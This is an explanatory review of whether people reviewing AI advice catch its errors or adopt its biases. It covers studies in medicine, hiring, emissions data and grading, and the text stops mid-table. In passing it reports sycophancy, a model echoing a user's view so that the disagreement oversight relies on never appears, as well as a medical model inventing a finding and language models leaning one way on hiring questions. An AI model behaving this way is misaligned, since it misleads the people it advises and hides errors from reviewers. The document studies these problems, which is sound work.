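# Human oversight of AI advice: do people correct a model's bias or come to agree with it?

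## What is a human in the loop supposed to do, and how is success measured?

Most AI systems that help with consequential decisions give advice, and a person decides. For example, a radiologist reads a scan that software has already marked, or a recruiter works through a list of applicants that a program has ranked. An arrangement in which an AI advises or proposes and a person must approve, change or reject the result has a *human in the loop*. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) write that a central promise of this arrangement is that the person will follow the system's correct recommendations and overrule the mistaken ones.

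*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the reviewer's task with an experiment on used-car prices. Each of 240 participants saw sixteen real listings from a German sales site, with photographs, mileage, equipment and the seller's asking price. GPT-5.1, an OpenAI language model, rated each price "reasonable" or "overpriced", and participants saw its verdict before making their own decision. Three automotive experts had determined the right answer for every car, and the researchers had chosen the listings so that the AI was right on exactly three in four.

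Participants overruled the AI in 30.5% of their decisions, and these changes were more than twice as likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one as the reverse. The groups scored between 61.8% and 66.9%, depending on how much detail the screen showed. They would have scored 75% by accepting every AI answer.

So a human check can make results worse. Two failures recur in this subject. In one, the person defers to the machine and approves its mistakes. In the other, a chatbot repeats what its user already believes, and the user takes this for a second opinion. The car buyers mostly made a third kind of error, distrusting good advice, and any fair measure of a reviewer has to count that too.

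*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or independent judgement. It reinforces *confirmation bias*, the habit of seeking or favouring evidence for what one already believes. Agreement may also make people less careful. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose among AI advisers, cites earlier work in which people who agreed with an AI's conclusion examined its reasoning less closely. *Pushback* is a user's challenge to an answer, whether or not the user is right, and a sycophantic model may give in to it in either case.

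### Four outcomes

When a question has a right answer and the AI has answered it, a review can end in four ways. The percentages below are shares of all decisions made by the car buyers who saw only the AI's overall verdict.

| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right | Correct adherence: 50.8% | Harmful override: 24.2% |
| AI is wrong | Harmful adherence: 14.1% | Corrective override: 10.9% |

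*Appropriate reliance* means accepting advice when it is right (top left) and rejecting it when it is wrong (bottom right). *Overreliance* means accepting an AI's advice when it is wrong (bottom left). Researchers often attribute the rejection of correct advice (top right) to *algorithm aversion*, meaning that people reject the advice because it comes from a machine, but this motive is hard to establish. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked military cadets and members of the public to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones with an adviser's help. They counted every rejection of correct advice from an algorithm as aversion, but conceded that some people may instead have been sure of their first answer.

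Overriding a correct system can do severe harm, whatever the motive. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it with their own wrong judgement.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated system's output without checking it enough, even when other evidence contradicts it. It leads to two kinds of error. A *commission error* is acting on wrong advice, which is the bottom-left cell of the table. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. Omission errors don't fit the table well because the reviewer never receives a recommendation to reject, and an experiment that always gives people advice cannot detect them.

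### From the control room to the cockpit

Engineers ran into these difficulties decades before language models. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes process plants and flight decks whose designers considered the human operator unreliable and automated as much as they could. The operator kept the tasks the designers could not automate, which in practice meant watching the machine and taking over when it failed.

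Bainbridge thought this was close to the worst possible division of labour. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. Making the operator keep a log does not solve this, because people can copy out figures without taking them in. Skills also fade with disuse, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may be a novice again when an emergency calls for more skill than usual.

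Bainbridge called monitoring a computer's decisions "an impossible task", and the part of the argument that applies best to AI advice concerns what the operator can know. A plant owner installs a computer because it decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, so the operator can't check in real time that it is following its rules and can only judge whether the output looks acceptable. And if human judgement was too poor to make the decision in the first place, it is unclear why that same judgement should overrule the computer.

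That argument is too strong for many present-day cases. Someone reviewing a car listing can see the photographs and judge the price without the AI. The argument applies most strongly where failures are rare and the reviewer has no independent way to find the answer. It has still held up over time. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review of three fields that depend on technology, found that speed and reliability had improved but the ironies remained.

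In the 1990s, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka tested this worry experimentally. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students used a simple flight simulator. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick while watching gauges and a map, and pressed buttons when certain events occurred. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters told this group that the aid could be wrong but the gauges were always right. Across 100 events, the aid stayed silent six times and gave a false instruction six times.

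Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aided group also followed an average of 3.92 of the six false instructions, even though gauges or a map on the same screen contradicted them. Overall, however, the aided group did better, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 compared with 83.68 for the unaided group.

The aid helped the students, but their supervision added less than one percentage point to the 88% accuracy the aid achieved alone. They were undergraduates earning course credit, and a joystick task took up most of their attention, so we shouldn't infer airline accident rates from their results.

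A follow-up with 144 students tested several remedies. Adding a second crew member, telling participants that they must verify the aid's directives, and printing the word "Verify" beside each directive made no difference. Teaching participants about omission and commission errors reduced the number of false instructions they obeyed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but they missed as many unannounced events as before.

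Professional pilots also showed automation bias. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) recounts simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system announced an engine fire that did not exist. The experimenters had reminded the pilots of five other indicators of fire. Nearly all of them still shut the engine down on the message alone, though they said in a questionnaire afterwards that such a message would not be enough. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues also studied pilots of highly computerised aircraft. Their paper, *Automation Bias*, describes the bias as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", meaning that people rely on the alert instead of checking other information. Some of their pilots later "remembered" confirming cues that had never appeared. Holding pilots formally accountable did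 not change their performance, but those who already felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors.

### What the common measures capture

Skitka could count errors because the experimenters had planted them. Most later research also plants errors, and adds a procedure from older work on human advice in which the participant answers alone, sees the advice, and answers again. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) calls this the judge-advisor framework. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on reliance and found that 20 of them used this two-step procedure.

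If a researcher records a person's answers before and after they see the AI's answer, the researcher can compute a *switch rate*. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines it as the number of times the person changed to the AI's answer, divided by the number of times the two disagreed at the start. Someone who initially disagrees with the AI on 20 cases and switches to its answer on 12 of them has a switch rate of 0.6.

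For numerical answers the usual measure is *weight of advice*:

(final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose a shopkeeper expects to sell 100 umbrellas, an AI forecasts 140, and the shopkeeper settles on 130. The shopkeeper has moved 30 of the 40 units toward the AI's forecast, so the weight of advice is 0.75. It would be 0 if the shopkeeper had ignored the advice and 1 if the shopkeeper had adopted it outright.

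The ratio becomes unreliable when the AI's forecast is close to the person's first forecast. If the AI had forecast 102 and the shopkeeper had gone to 105, the weight would be 2.5, and if the AI had also forecast 100, the weight would be undefined. Researchers therefore trim their data. For example, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) drops cases in which the advice and first forecast are less than five units apart, then sets any remaining ratio below zero to zero and any above one to one. With these adjustments, its participants gave a personal AI a weight of 0.41 and a human expert 0.44.

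Neither measure shows whether the person was right to change their answer. If the shop goes on to sell 100 umbrellas, a weight of 0.75 reflects a mistake.

Plain agreement is an even weaker measure, though it is the easiest for an organisation to get from its logs. If an AI is right in 90 of 100 cases, two reviewers who each approve 90 of its recommendations have the same agreement rate but can differ widely in accuracy. One might reject exactly the ten wrong recommendations and finish with 100 correct decisions, while the other rejects ten right ones, approves all the errors and finishes with 80. Agreement also overstates the AI's influence, because it includes cases where the person would have given the same answer without the advice. In one task in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants saw three AI advisers that all gave the same answer. Final decisions matched that answer 91%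 of the time, but the switch rate was only 0.56.

The remedy is to score right and wrong advice separately. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, 2023) gives the two scores that many experiments now use. The first is how often people end up right when they began wrong and the AI was right. The second is how often people keep their answer when they began right and the AI was wrong.

Researchers still disagree about how to score cases where a person and an AI independently make the same mistake. Raees and Papangelis explain that an older tradition counts these cases as overreliance if the person sticks with the error, while Schemmer's scores exclude them because the advice changed nothing. The exclusion makes sense for measuring influence, but it is a serious gap for measuring oversight, since review is supposed to stop such shared errors.

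The rate at which people follow wrong advice also depends on which trials are counted. In the aircraft study by Kahn and colleagues, members of the public followed wrong advice from the AI in 9% of all the trials analysed. The adjusted estimate was 18.2% for trials in which the AI was wrong. Both figures are correct, but only the second describes how people respond to an error.

The two-step procedure may make reviewers look better than they would in the many workplaces that show the AI's advice straight away. Participants who commit to an answer before seeing the AI's have some protection against *anchoring*, the pull of the first answer or number a person sees. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) works around missing first answers by comparing people who saw the advice with a control group who judged the same cases unaided, though this measures the behaviour of groups rather than individuals.

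Sycophancy is a more serious problem for scoring because every measure so far assumes that the advice is fixed before the person gives an opinion. If a model adjusts its answer to match what the user has just said, a mistaken user receives mistaken advice. The two never disagree, so there is no switch to count. Schemmer's scores exclude the case, and it appears in an agreement log as ordinary agreement.

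### When review improves on the AI alone

For a task with two possible answers, three numbers settle how well the pair does. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *c* the share of its right advice that the person follows, and *r* the share of its wrong advice that the person rejects. With only two options, rejecting a wrong answer means choosing the right one, so

team accuracy = a·c + (1 − a)·r

Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time, and a reviewer follows 95% of its correct advice and corrects 30% of its errors. In every 100 decisions, the reviewer corrects 3 errors and introduces 4.5 new ones on average. The team's accuracy is therefore 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.885, lower than the AI's 0.90 alone.

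Review beats the unaided AI only if

(1 − a)·r > a·(1 − c)

or, in words, if the errors caught outnumber the good answers overturned. In this example the reviewer would have to catch more than 45% of the errors to be worth having. Dividing through gives a form that is easier to carry around: the rate of rejecting wrong advice must exceed the rate of rejecting right advice by a factor of more than a/(1 − a). For an AI that is right 75% of the time the factor is 3. At 90% it is 9, and at 99% it is 99. A reviewer who overturns 5% of the right answers of a 99%-accurate system leaves the team worse off even after catching every single error. This is Bainbridge's point about good automation, in numbers.

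The car buyers who saw only the overall verdict followed 67.8% of the right advice and rejected 43.8% of the wrong advice. So they were about 1.4 times as likely to reject a wrong verdict as a right one, but they needed to be more than 3 times as likely.

Under the formula, a team can also improve without anybody reviewing better. In the group that saw the most detail, including written explanations, accuracy rose to 66.9%. The share of right advice followed rose to 77.4%, while the share of wrong advice rejected fell to 35.4%. These people agreed with the AI more often whether it was right or wrong, and their accuracy rose because it was usually right. Schoeffer argues in *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy* that, in general, following an AI more often can raise expected accuracy even if people get no better at telling good recommendations from bad. *A Decision Theoretic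 Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) accordingly treats how often people follow advice and how well they tell cases apart as separate sources of loss.

The car buyers had some ability to tell good advice from bad. Across all groups, they followed the AI 69.5% of the time. If they had followed it at random at that rate, they would have been right in just under 60% of cases, but they were right in about 64%.

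The arithmetic has limits. It gives every error the same weight, although a missed tumour is usually more serious than a needless second scan. With more than two options, a person can replace a wrong answer with another wrong one, so catching errors helps less. The arithmetic also compares the team with the AI alone. A hospital that would otherwise have no AI may care more about whether the team beats the unaided doctor, and the students in Skitka's study succeeded by that standard.

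Designers have tried to shift the balance by changing how people review advice and when the AI gives it. *Cognitive forcing* is an interface step that makes people think before they can accept advice, such as by recording their own answer first, and is meant to raise *r*. In *selective prediction*, the AI withholds its answer on some cases and leaves them to the person. This works best if the system's stated confidence is *calibrated*, meaning that it matches how often the system is right, so about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence should be correct. Calibrated confidence would also show reviewers where to spend effort. On a batch of cases where the AI is right only 60% of the time, the required factor drops to 1.5, which the car buyers' 1.4 nearly meets.

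## How often do people catch an AI's mistake?

The break-even calculations need a value for *r*, the share of wrong advice that a reviewer rejects. Researchers estimate *r* by giving people advice that the researchers know is wrong. Their estimates range from about one error in five to more than nine in ten, and differences between the experiments explain much of that spread.

### Wrong suggestions in front of doctors

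The lowest figures come from breast screening. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed came from an AI system but the researchers had chosen. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

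| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong | Implied accuracy over the 40 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | about 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | about 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | about 71% |

The last column weights the two rates by their shares of the 40 test images. The system's suggestions alone scored 70% on those images, and only the most experienced readers did better, by about one point. Inexperienced readers were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that overstated the danger, which can lead to needless tests for a healthy woman.

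These numbers are not a forecast for a real clinic. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) points out that a 30% error rate is far above that of products in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the readings. There are also no unaided readings to compare with. Some radiologists would have misjudged some of those 12 images without AI, although the difficulty of the images seems unlikely to explain a fall from 80% to 20%.

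In a smaller study that did include an unaided comparison, ten readers from the British breast-screening service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Sánchez reports that when the AI had missed a cancer (an omission error), the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. According to *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, readers also looked at those cancers less often and for less time. The researchers chose a test set with many AI errors, so the drop may be a different size in routine screening.

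An average can hide losses among the most skilled readers. Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026), in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, summarise an older analysis of software that marks possible cancers on scans. The software raised sensitivity, the share of cancers caught, by 1.6 percentage points among the readers worst at telling cancers from harmless features, but lowered it by 14.5 points among the six best.

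*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan worked through six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They could choose whether to consult written diagnostic recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual resources. Half the physicians received unaltered recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

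Reviewers who did not know which group each physician was in scored the quality of the physicians' reasoning. Scores averaged 84.9% with sound advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. The physicians' leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. About 70% of participants in each group chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a medical digest.

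Those averages cover all six cases, including three in which the advice was sound. If the physicians in the flawed-advice group did as well on those three cases as the other group did, their leading diagnosis was right about 62% of the time in the three flawed cases. That is a serious loss of accuracy, but they still did much better than the mammogram readers. Part of the difference may be because some physicians never opened the recommendation.

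The comparison group had good AI advice, so the gap combines the effect of being misled with the loss of useful help. A group with no AI could have separated the two. The trial also can't show whether the course helped, because everyone had taken it. In a 2026 follow-up with 72 physicians, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, three of six recommendations were again wrong, and warning cues raised scores by 7.6 points.

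### When advice overturns a right answer

Researchers who record people's answers before showing them advice can also count how often the advice turns a right answer into a wrong one. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate by eye the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. Each expert judged 20 images alone, then the same 20 at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen.

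The errors in this experiment came from a working AI model and were not planted. The model had been trained on only one of the three image collections in the test. It was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. The researchers counted an estimate of the share of tumour cells as right if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value, because one DNA sequencing method needs at least that share.

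In 38 of the 560 aided assessments, or about 7%, an expert who had been on the right side of the 25% line followed the AI to the wrong side. In 29, an expert followed it from the wrong side to the right one. So these experts lost slightly more correct calls than they gained by following the AI. Yet their estimates came closer to the truth on average. Without time pressure, the mean error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7. Both results are possible because an estimate can improve a great deal without crossing the 25% line, or cross it after a small change.

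The experts also anchored on the AI's number. In a statistical model of their final estimates, the AI's number had a weight of 0.44 and the expert's own earlier number had a weight of 0.55. The anchoring occurred whether the AI's number would improve or worsen the expert's estimate. When the experts had only ten seconds per image, as they did for half the images, the AI's weight rose to 0.48. They didn't change right answers to wrong ones more often under this time limit, but their wrong estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points, compared with 19.4 for the other images.

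The 7% is less certain than it looks because the experts never did a second reading without the AI. Estimates by eye vary from day to day, so an estimate near the 25% cutoff could cross that cutoff on a second reading even with no AI involved. An unknown number of the 38 harmful changes and the 29 helpful ones would therefore have happened anyway.

*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* compared 185 medical students' diagnoses before and after they used AI. Accuracy rose overall, but 26 students got worse while 65 improved. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the remaining students did, so a high rating did not indicate whether the AI had helped.

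### Checking numbers against a table

Many reviewers do work more clerical than diagnosis, such as checking a figure that a model has extracted from a document. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) gave 2,784 people in the United States tables from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Each table came with a value that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, and participants marked the value as correct or incorrect.

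Companies report emissions in three "scopes": their own operations, the electricity they buy, and everything else from supplier to customer. The researchers wrote the values themselves and based the wrong ones on errors language models had made on this task. They scored seven tables per person, and four of the seven values were wrong.

| What was wrong with the value | Share of participants who caught it |
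|---|---|
| Altered digits | 82% |
| Right number from the wrong year or scope | about 77% |
| Breach of the definition of a valid figure | 31% |

The rules for a valid figure were on the screen the whole time. Participants caught errors that they could find by matching a number to a cell, but mostly missed those that required them to understand what the number meant. The same gap in understanding made them reject correct figures. For example, only 21% accepted the AI's correct figure for a table from a BlackBerry report, where they had to know that there are two ways to count emissions from purchased electricity.

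Participants judged 66% to 68% of the values correctly. The supposed AI got only three of the seven right (43%), so human review helped considerably, as the break-even rule predicts for a poor system. Participants spent about as long on wrong values (54 seconds on average) as on right ones (55 seconds), which suggests that they didn't hesitate over most of the errors they missed. People marked fewer values as wrong when they also had to type in the right ones.

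Beck and colleagues had no group working without AI suggestions, so it is unclear whether people missed the rule-based errors because of the AI's confident statement or because they would have misread the table anyway.

### Evidence that people do catch errors

Human reviewers look much better in the aircraft experiment by Kahn and colleagues. The researchers focused on the easier rounds, in which participants could find the answer themselves by comparing the aircraft's wings and tail with a guide. The 236 cadets from West Point, the US Army's academy, switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice in 3.9% of these rounds, or an adjusted 8.3% of those in which the AI was wrong. Among 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education, the rates were more than twice as high, at 9% and 18.2%.

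When the AI misidentified an aircraft, cadets switched to its answer less than one time in ten. That figure slightly overstates how well they did, because it leaves out cases where a cadet had already made the same error as the AI. This omission matters more for the public, who scored 52% in the practice rounds, little better than guessing between two options, compared with 77% for the cadets. People who can do a task are harder to mislead about it, but the cadets' advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores.

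Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected right advice far more often than they followed wrong advice, with "algorithm aversion" in 44.4% of trials for the cadets and 45.1% for the public. These percentages probably overstate how suspicious people are of AI, because the researchers defined following the advice as switching to it. Their total of 516 cadet trials is almost exactly the number of easy rounds in which cadets received AI advice, so it seems to include rounds in which a cadet had already given the right answer and the AI agreed. The car buyers are clearer evidence that people reject good advice, since they turned down about a third of the correct verdicts.

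In medicine, the strongest case for oversight of a language model comes from *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026). The study used the records of 107 real patients with suspected inherited heart disease. Two general cardiologists from a pool of nine assessed each patient from test results, one of them with help from AMIE, an experimental Google system built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. AMIE supplied a full written assessment and answered questions about it.

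Specialists who did not know which assessments were written with AMIE found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of those written with it and 24.3% of those written without it. Important content was missing from 17.8% of the aided assessments and 37.4% of the unaided ones. The specialists preferred the aided assessment in 46.7% of cases and the unaided one in 32.7%, and called the rest a tie.

In one case, AMIE invented a heart muscle abnormality that was not in the imaging report, and withdrew it when the cardiologist asked. In another, AMIE, which had no access to the test dates, treated two measurements of the heart's pumping as contradictory until a cardiologist checked the chart and found that the patient had received treatment between the tests. A reviewer with information that the machine lacks is in a far better position to catch mistakes than Bainbridge's plant operator.

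O'Sullivan and colleagues conclude that supervising cardiologists identify such hallucinations, or unsupported statements, most of the time. Their evidence for this is thin. The cardiologists reported a hallucination that was probably clinically significant in 6.5% of cases and none at all in 91.6%, but these figures include only the hallucinations they noticed, and we can't calculate a catch rate without knowing how many they missed. The error rates in the finished assessments are firmer evidence, because specialists judged the assessments blind. They show that any mistakes the cardiologists adopted from AMIE did not cancel out its help.

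Large trials of image-reading software support the same conclusion. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial that randomised 105,934 women to AI-supported breast screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. The AI-supported readers found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and did 44% less reading. Screening correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76), which gave no sign that readers were missing more. In a colonoscopy trial with 685 patients, doctors found precancerous growths in 54.8% of patients when software pointed out possible growths, compared with 40.4% without it.

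Neither trial measured how often doctors overruled the software's mistakes. Readers in the Swedish trial may have been as easy to mislead as those in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, but software that is seldom wrong would rarely mislead them.

### Better than the doctor, worse than the model

People who resist a model's bad advice can still fail to use its good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American physicians difficult written cases, with or without access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not test why access to the model helped the physicians so little. They may have asked it poor questions, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

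*When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, found that people working with an AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining the two tended to help when the person was better alone and to hurt when the AI was. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating content went better.

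Those experiments predate today's models, so they are out of date about the technology, but their lesson about supervision probably matters more now. Adding a person tended to reduce accuracy on tasks where the AI was better than the person, and the number of such tasks grows as models improve.

More recent syntheses have not replaced that meta-analysis. Sánchez's review of October 2026 finds consistent gains when software points to something specific in an image, but not in open-ended diagnosis. However, a single author chose the studies and did not pool their results. An older medical meta-analysis, cited by Rosbach and colleagues, estimated that faulty decision support raised the chance of a wrong clinical judgement by 26%.

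### Why the rates differ so much

The headline percentages have different denominators, and some measure success while others measure failure.

| Experiment | How often the advice was wrong | Did people answer first? | Result | Share of what? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of 40 images | No | 20% to 46% rated correctly | Images with a wrong suggestion |
| Trial of 44 physicians | 3 of 6 cases | Not required | 76% correct leading diagnosis | All cases, flawed or not |
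| Rosbach and colleagues | Large errors on about half the images | Yes, at least two weeks earlier | 7% changed from right to wrong | All aided estimates |
| Beck and colleagues | 4 of 7 values | No | 31% to 82% caught | Wrong values, by type of error |
| Kahn and colleagues | Varied at random | Yes, moments earlier | 8% and 18% switched to the wrong answer | Easy rounds with wrong AI advice |
| O’Sullivan and colleagues | Unknown | No | 6.5% with a serious hallucination reported | All cases assessed with AMIE |

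The pathologists' 7%, for example, is a share of all 560 assessments, including those in which the AI was right and those in which the expert was wrong from the start. If a correct expert faced a wrong AI in 140 of them, the 38 harmful changes would be 27% of the occasions on which the expert could have been misled. An older review found that right answers turned wrong in 6% to 11% of medical consultations with decision software. Rosbach and colleagues consider this consistent with their result, but such figures are weak evidence of how a doctor responds to an error.

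The evidence is strongest that people catch fewer mistakes when checking is harder, because Beck and colleagues varied the difficulty within one experiment. The same people, on the same screen and for the same pay, caught 82% of altered digits and 31% of breaches of the rules. The pattern also holds across the other studies. Participants in the aircraft study could compare a shape with a guide, whereas a radiologist choosing between BI-RADS categories has only professional judgement to check the suggestion against. A doctor can look at a spot marked on an image in a moment, but checking a written diagnosis takes nearly as much reasoning as making one. Sánchez proposes that this is why software that marks spots has helped doctors more than written diagnoses have, though nobody has tested that explanation directly.

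In both experiments that required people to answer before seeing the AI's answer, they changed relatively few right answers to wrong ones. Comparing these experiments with other studies can't show whether answering first was the reason, because the aircraft in one were easy to check and most of the pathologists in the other had over 15 years' experience. Answering first also does little to help someone whose own answer is wrong in the same way as the AI's.

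Experiments that plant frequent errors may exaggerate how many mistakes a reviewer would catch in a system that is nearly always right, because frequent errors give people a chance to grow suspicious. A review that Kahn and colleagues cite found more automation bias when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. However, early errors do not always make people more cautious. Beck and colleagues made the first three values either all right or all wrong, and this made no meaningful difference to how participants treated the next seven.

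Frequent errors also exaggerate the total damage. A reviewer who catches one error in five lets through 24 mistakes per 100 cases if the system is wrong 30% of the time, but fewer than one per 100 if it is wrong 1% of the time. A hospital therefore needs to know the AI's real error rate as well as how often its staff catch errors, and reviewing cases one by one may not reveal the error rate. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial program, to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Sánchez describes an outside evaluation of 38,455 hospital stays, which found that the program missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians saw the alerts one patient at a time, and routine use had not revealed the problem.

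## Do people correct an AI's systematic bias, or adopt it?

Reviewing cases one at a time can also hide *systematic bias*, meaning errors that are consistently in the same direction, such as marks that are always too low for pupils from one school. These errors add up across a group, while random errors, which can still harm individuals, largely cancel out because some make the result too high and others too low.

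A single case rarely shows whether an AI's error is random or systematic. Suppose a hiring tool recommends two of four equally qualified applicants, two of whom are White. A tool that chose at random would recommend both White applicants one time in six, so a recruiter who sees this once has little reason for suspicion. The probability of it happening five times in a row by chance is 1 in 7,776, but the recruiter will notice the pattern only by keeping count across vacancies. Each shortlist is also defensible on its own, because everyone on it can do the job.

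Consulting several AI models doesn't help people correct a bias that all the models share. *BiasLab* (2026), a test of language models on workplace questions, reports that the models' answers leaned consistently to one side on topics such as remote work and uniformly favoured using AI in hiring. An employer who asked several chatbots whether to use AI in hiring could mistake their shared bias for independent agreement.

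### A biased shortlist

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reviewers would correct racial bias in a hiring tool. The researchers recruited 575 people in the United States to screen job applicants online, and 528 provided usable data. For each job, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Four of the applicants had work histories of similar quality, based on scores from separate raters. Two of these four were White, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. The CVs signalled race through names and details such as a post in a Black student association. The fifth applicant was plainly unqualified, so the researchers could discard decisions by people who weren't paying attention.

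Each participant screened applicants for four jobs, the first without AI. For the other three, a simulated AI gave neutral, moderately biased and severely biased recommendations, in random order. The neutral AI recommended one applicant from each group. The severely biased AI recommended both applicants from one group and neither from the other. The moderately biased AI either matched the preference for White applicants that the researchers had measured in three real language models or reversed it.

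Participants had to fill three places from four qualified applicants, so one group got two places and the other got one. The table shows how often the AI favoured White applicants and how often participants gave them two places.

| AI's recommendations | High-status jobs: AI | High-status jobs: participants | Low-status jobs: AI | Low-status jobs: participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
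| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderate bias, as in real models | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Moderate bias, reversed | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Severe bias, matching racial stereotypes | 100% | 90% | 0% | 14% |
| Severe bias, against racial stereotypes | 0% | 9% | 100% | 85% |

When the advice was neutral or moderately biased, participants' choices were statistically indistinguishable from the AI's. They measurably resisted only severe bias, and still followed it about 90% of the time for high-status jobs and 85% for low-status ones.

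The 90% figure means that the favoured group got two of the three places in nine decisions out of ten, compared with about half of decisions made without AI. It is not the group's share of the people chosen, because even someone who followed the AI completely had to give the third place to an applicant from the other group.

The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) interprets the gap between 90% and 100% as a sign that people may recognise the bias but be unable to cancel it. That is possible, but people who noticed no bias would also sometimes have preferred a different applicant. Even among participants who called the AI's recommendations poor, severe bias against White applicants for high-status jobs reduced how often they selected a majority of White applicants by about 45 percentage points.

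The experiment's results probably apply better to close calls than to hiring in general. The four applicants were equally good, so participants could follow the AI without choosing a worse one, and could use its advice as a tie-breaker. Recruiters might resist more if the AI passed over someone clearly better. Participants also saw severe bias in only one job, so they had no series of cases in which to notice a pattern. In an earlier experiment that Wilson and colleagues cite, people relied less on biased recommendations when they noticed the bias.

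Some participants took an *implicit association test* before screening applicants. This test, which employers often include in bias training, measures how strongly people link two ideas, here race and social status, by how quickly they sort words and pictures. Wilson and colleagues report that taking it first could raise the selection of applicants who did not fit the stereotype for the job by 13%. The evidence is weak because, although the order of the tasks made a statistically significant difference to how job status affected choices, none of the individual comparisons was significant. The 13% also measures a rise in selections rather than a fall in bias, and because it is an average that includes decisions made without AI, it doesn't show that the test helped anyone resist biased advice.

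### An unfair mark, from a colleague or a machine

Reviewers should find bias easier to correct when they can see that a particular recommendation is wrong. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to each review one piece of student work with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. The researchers attributed the mark at random to a human colleague or an AI. A list beside the work showed which of its five answers were correct, so teachers could easily work out the fair mark.

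In the harsh version, four answers were correct and the work deserved 8, so the suggestion was three points too low. In the lenient version, one answer was correct and the work deserved 2, so the suggestion was three points too high. The researchers measured how far each teacher's mark was from the mark the work deserved.

| Suggested mark | Average distance, "colleague" label | Average distance, "AI" label | Adjusted effect of the AI label (95% confidence interval) |
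|---|---|---|---|
| Three points too harsh | 1.384 | 1.584 | +0.300 (0.104 to 0.496) |
| Three points too lenient | 1.930 | 1.813 | −0.108 (−0.627 to 0.412) |

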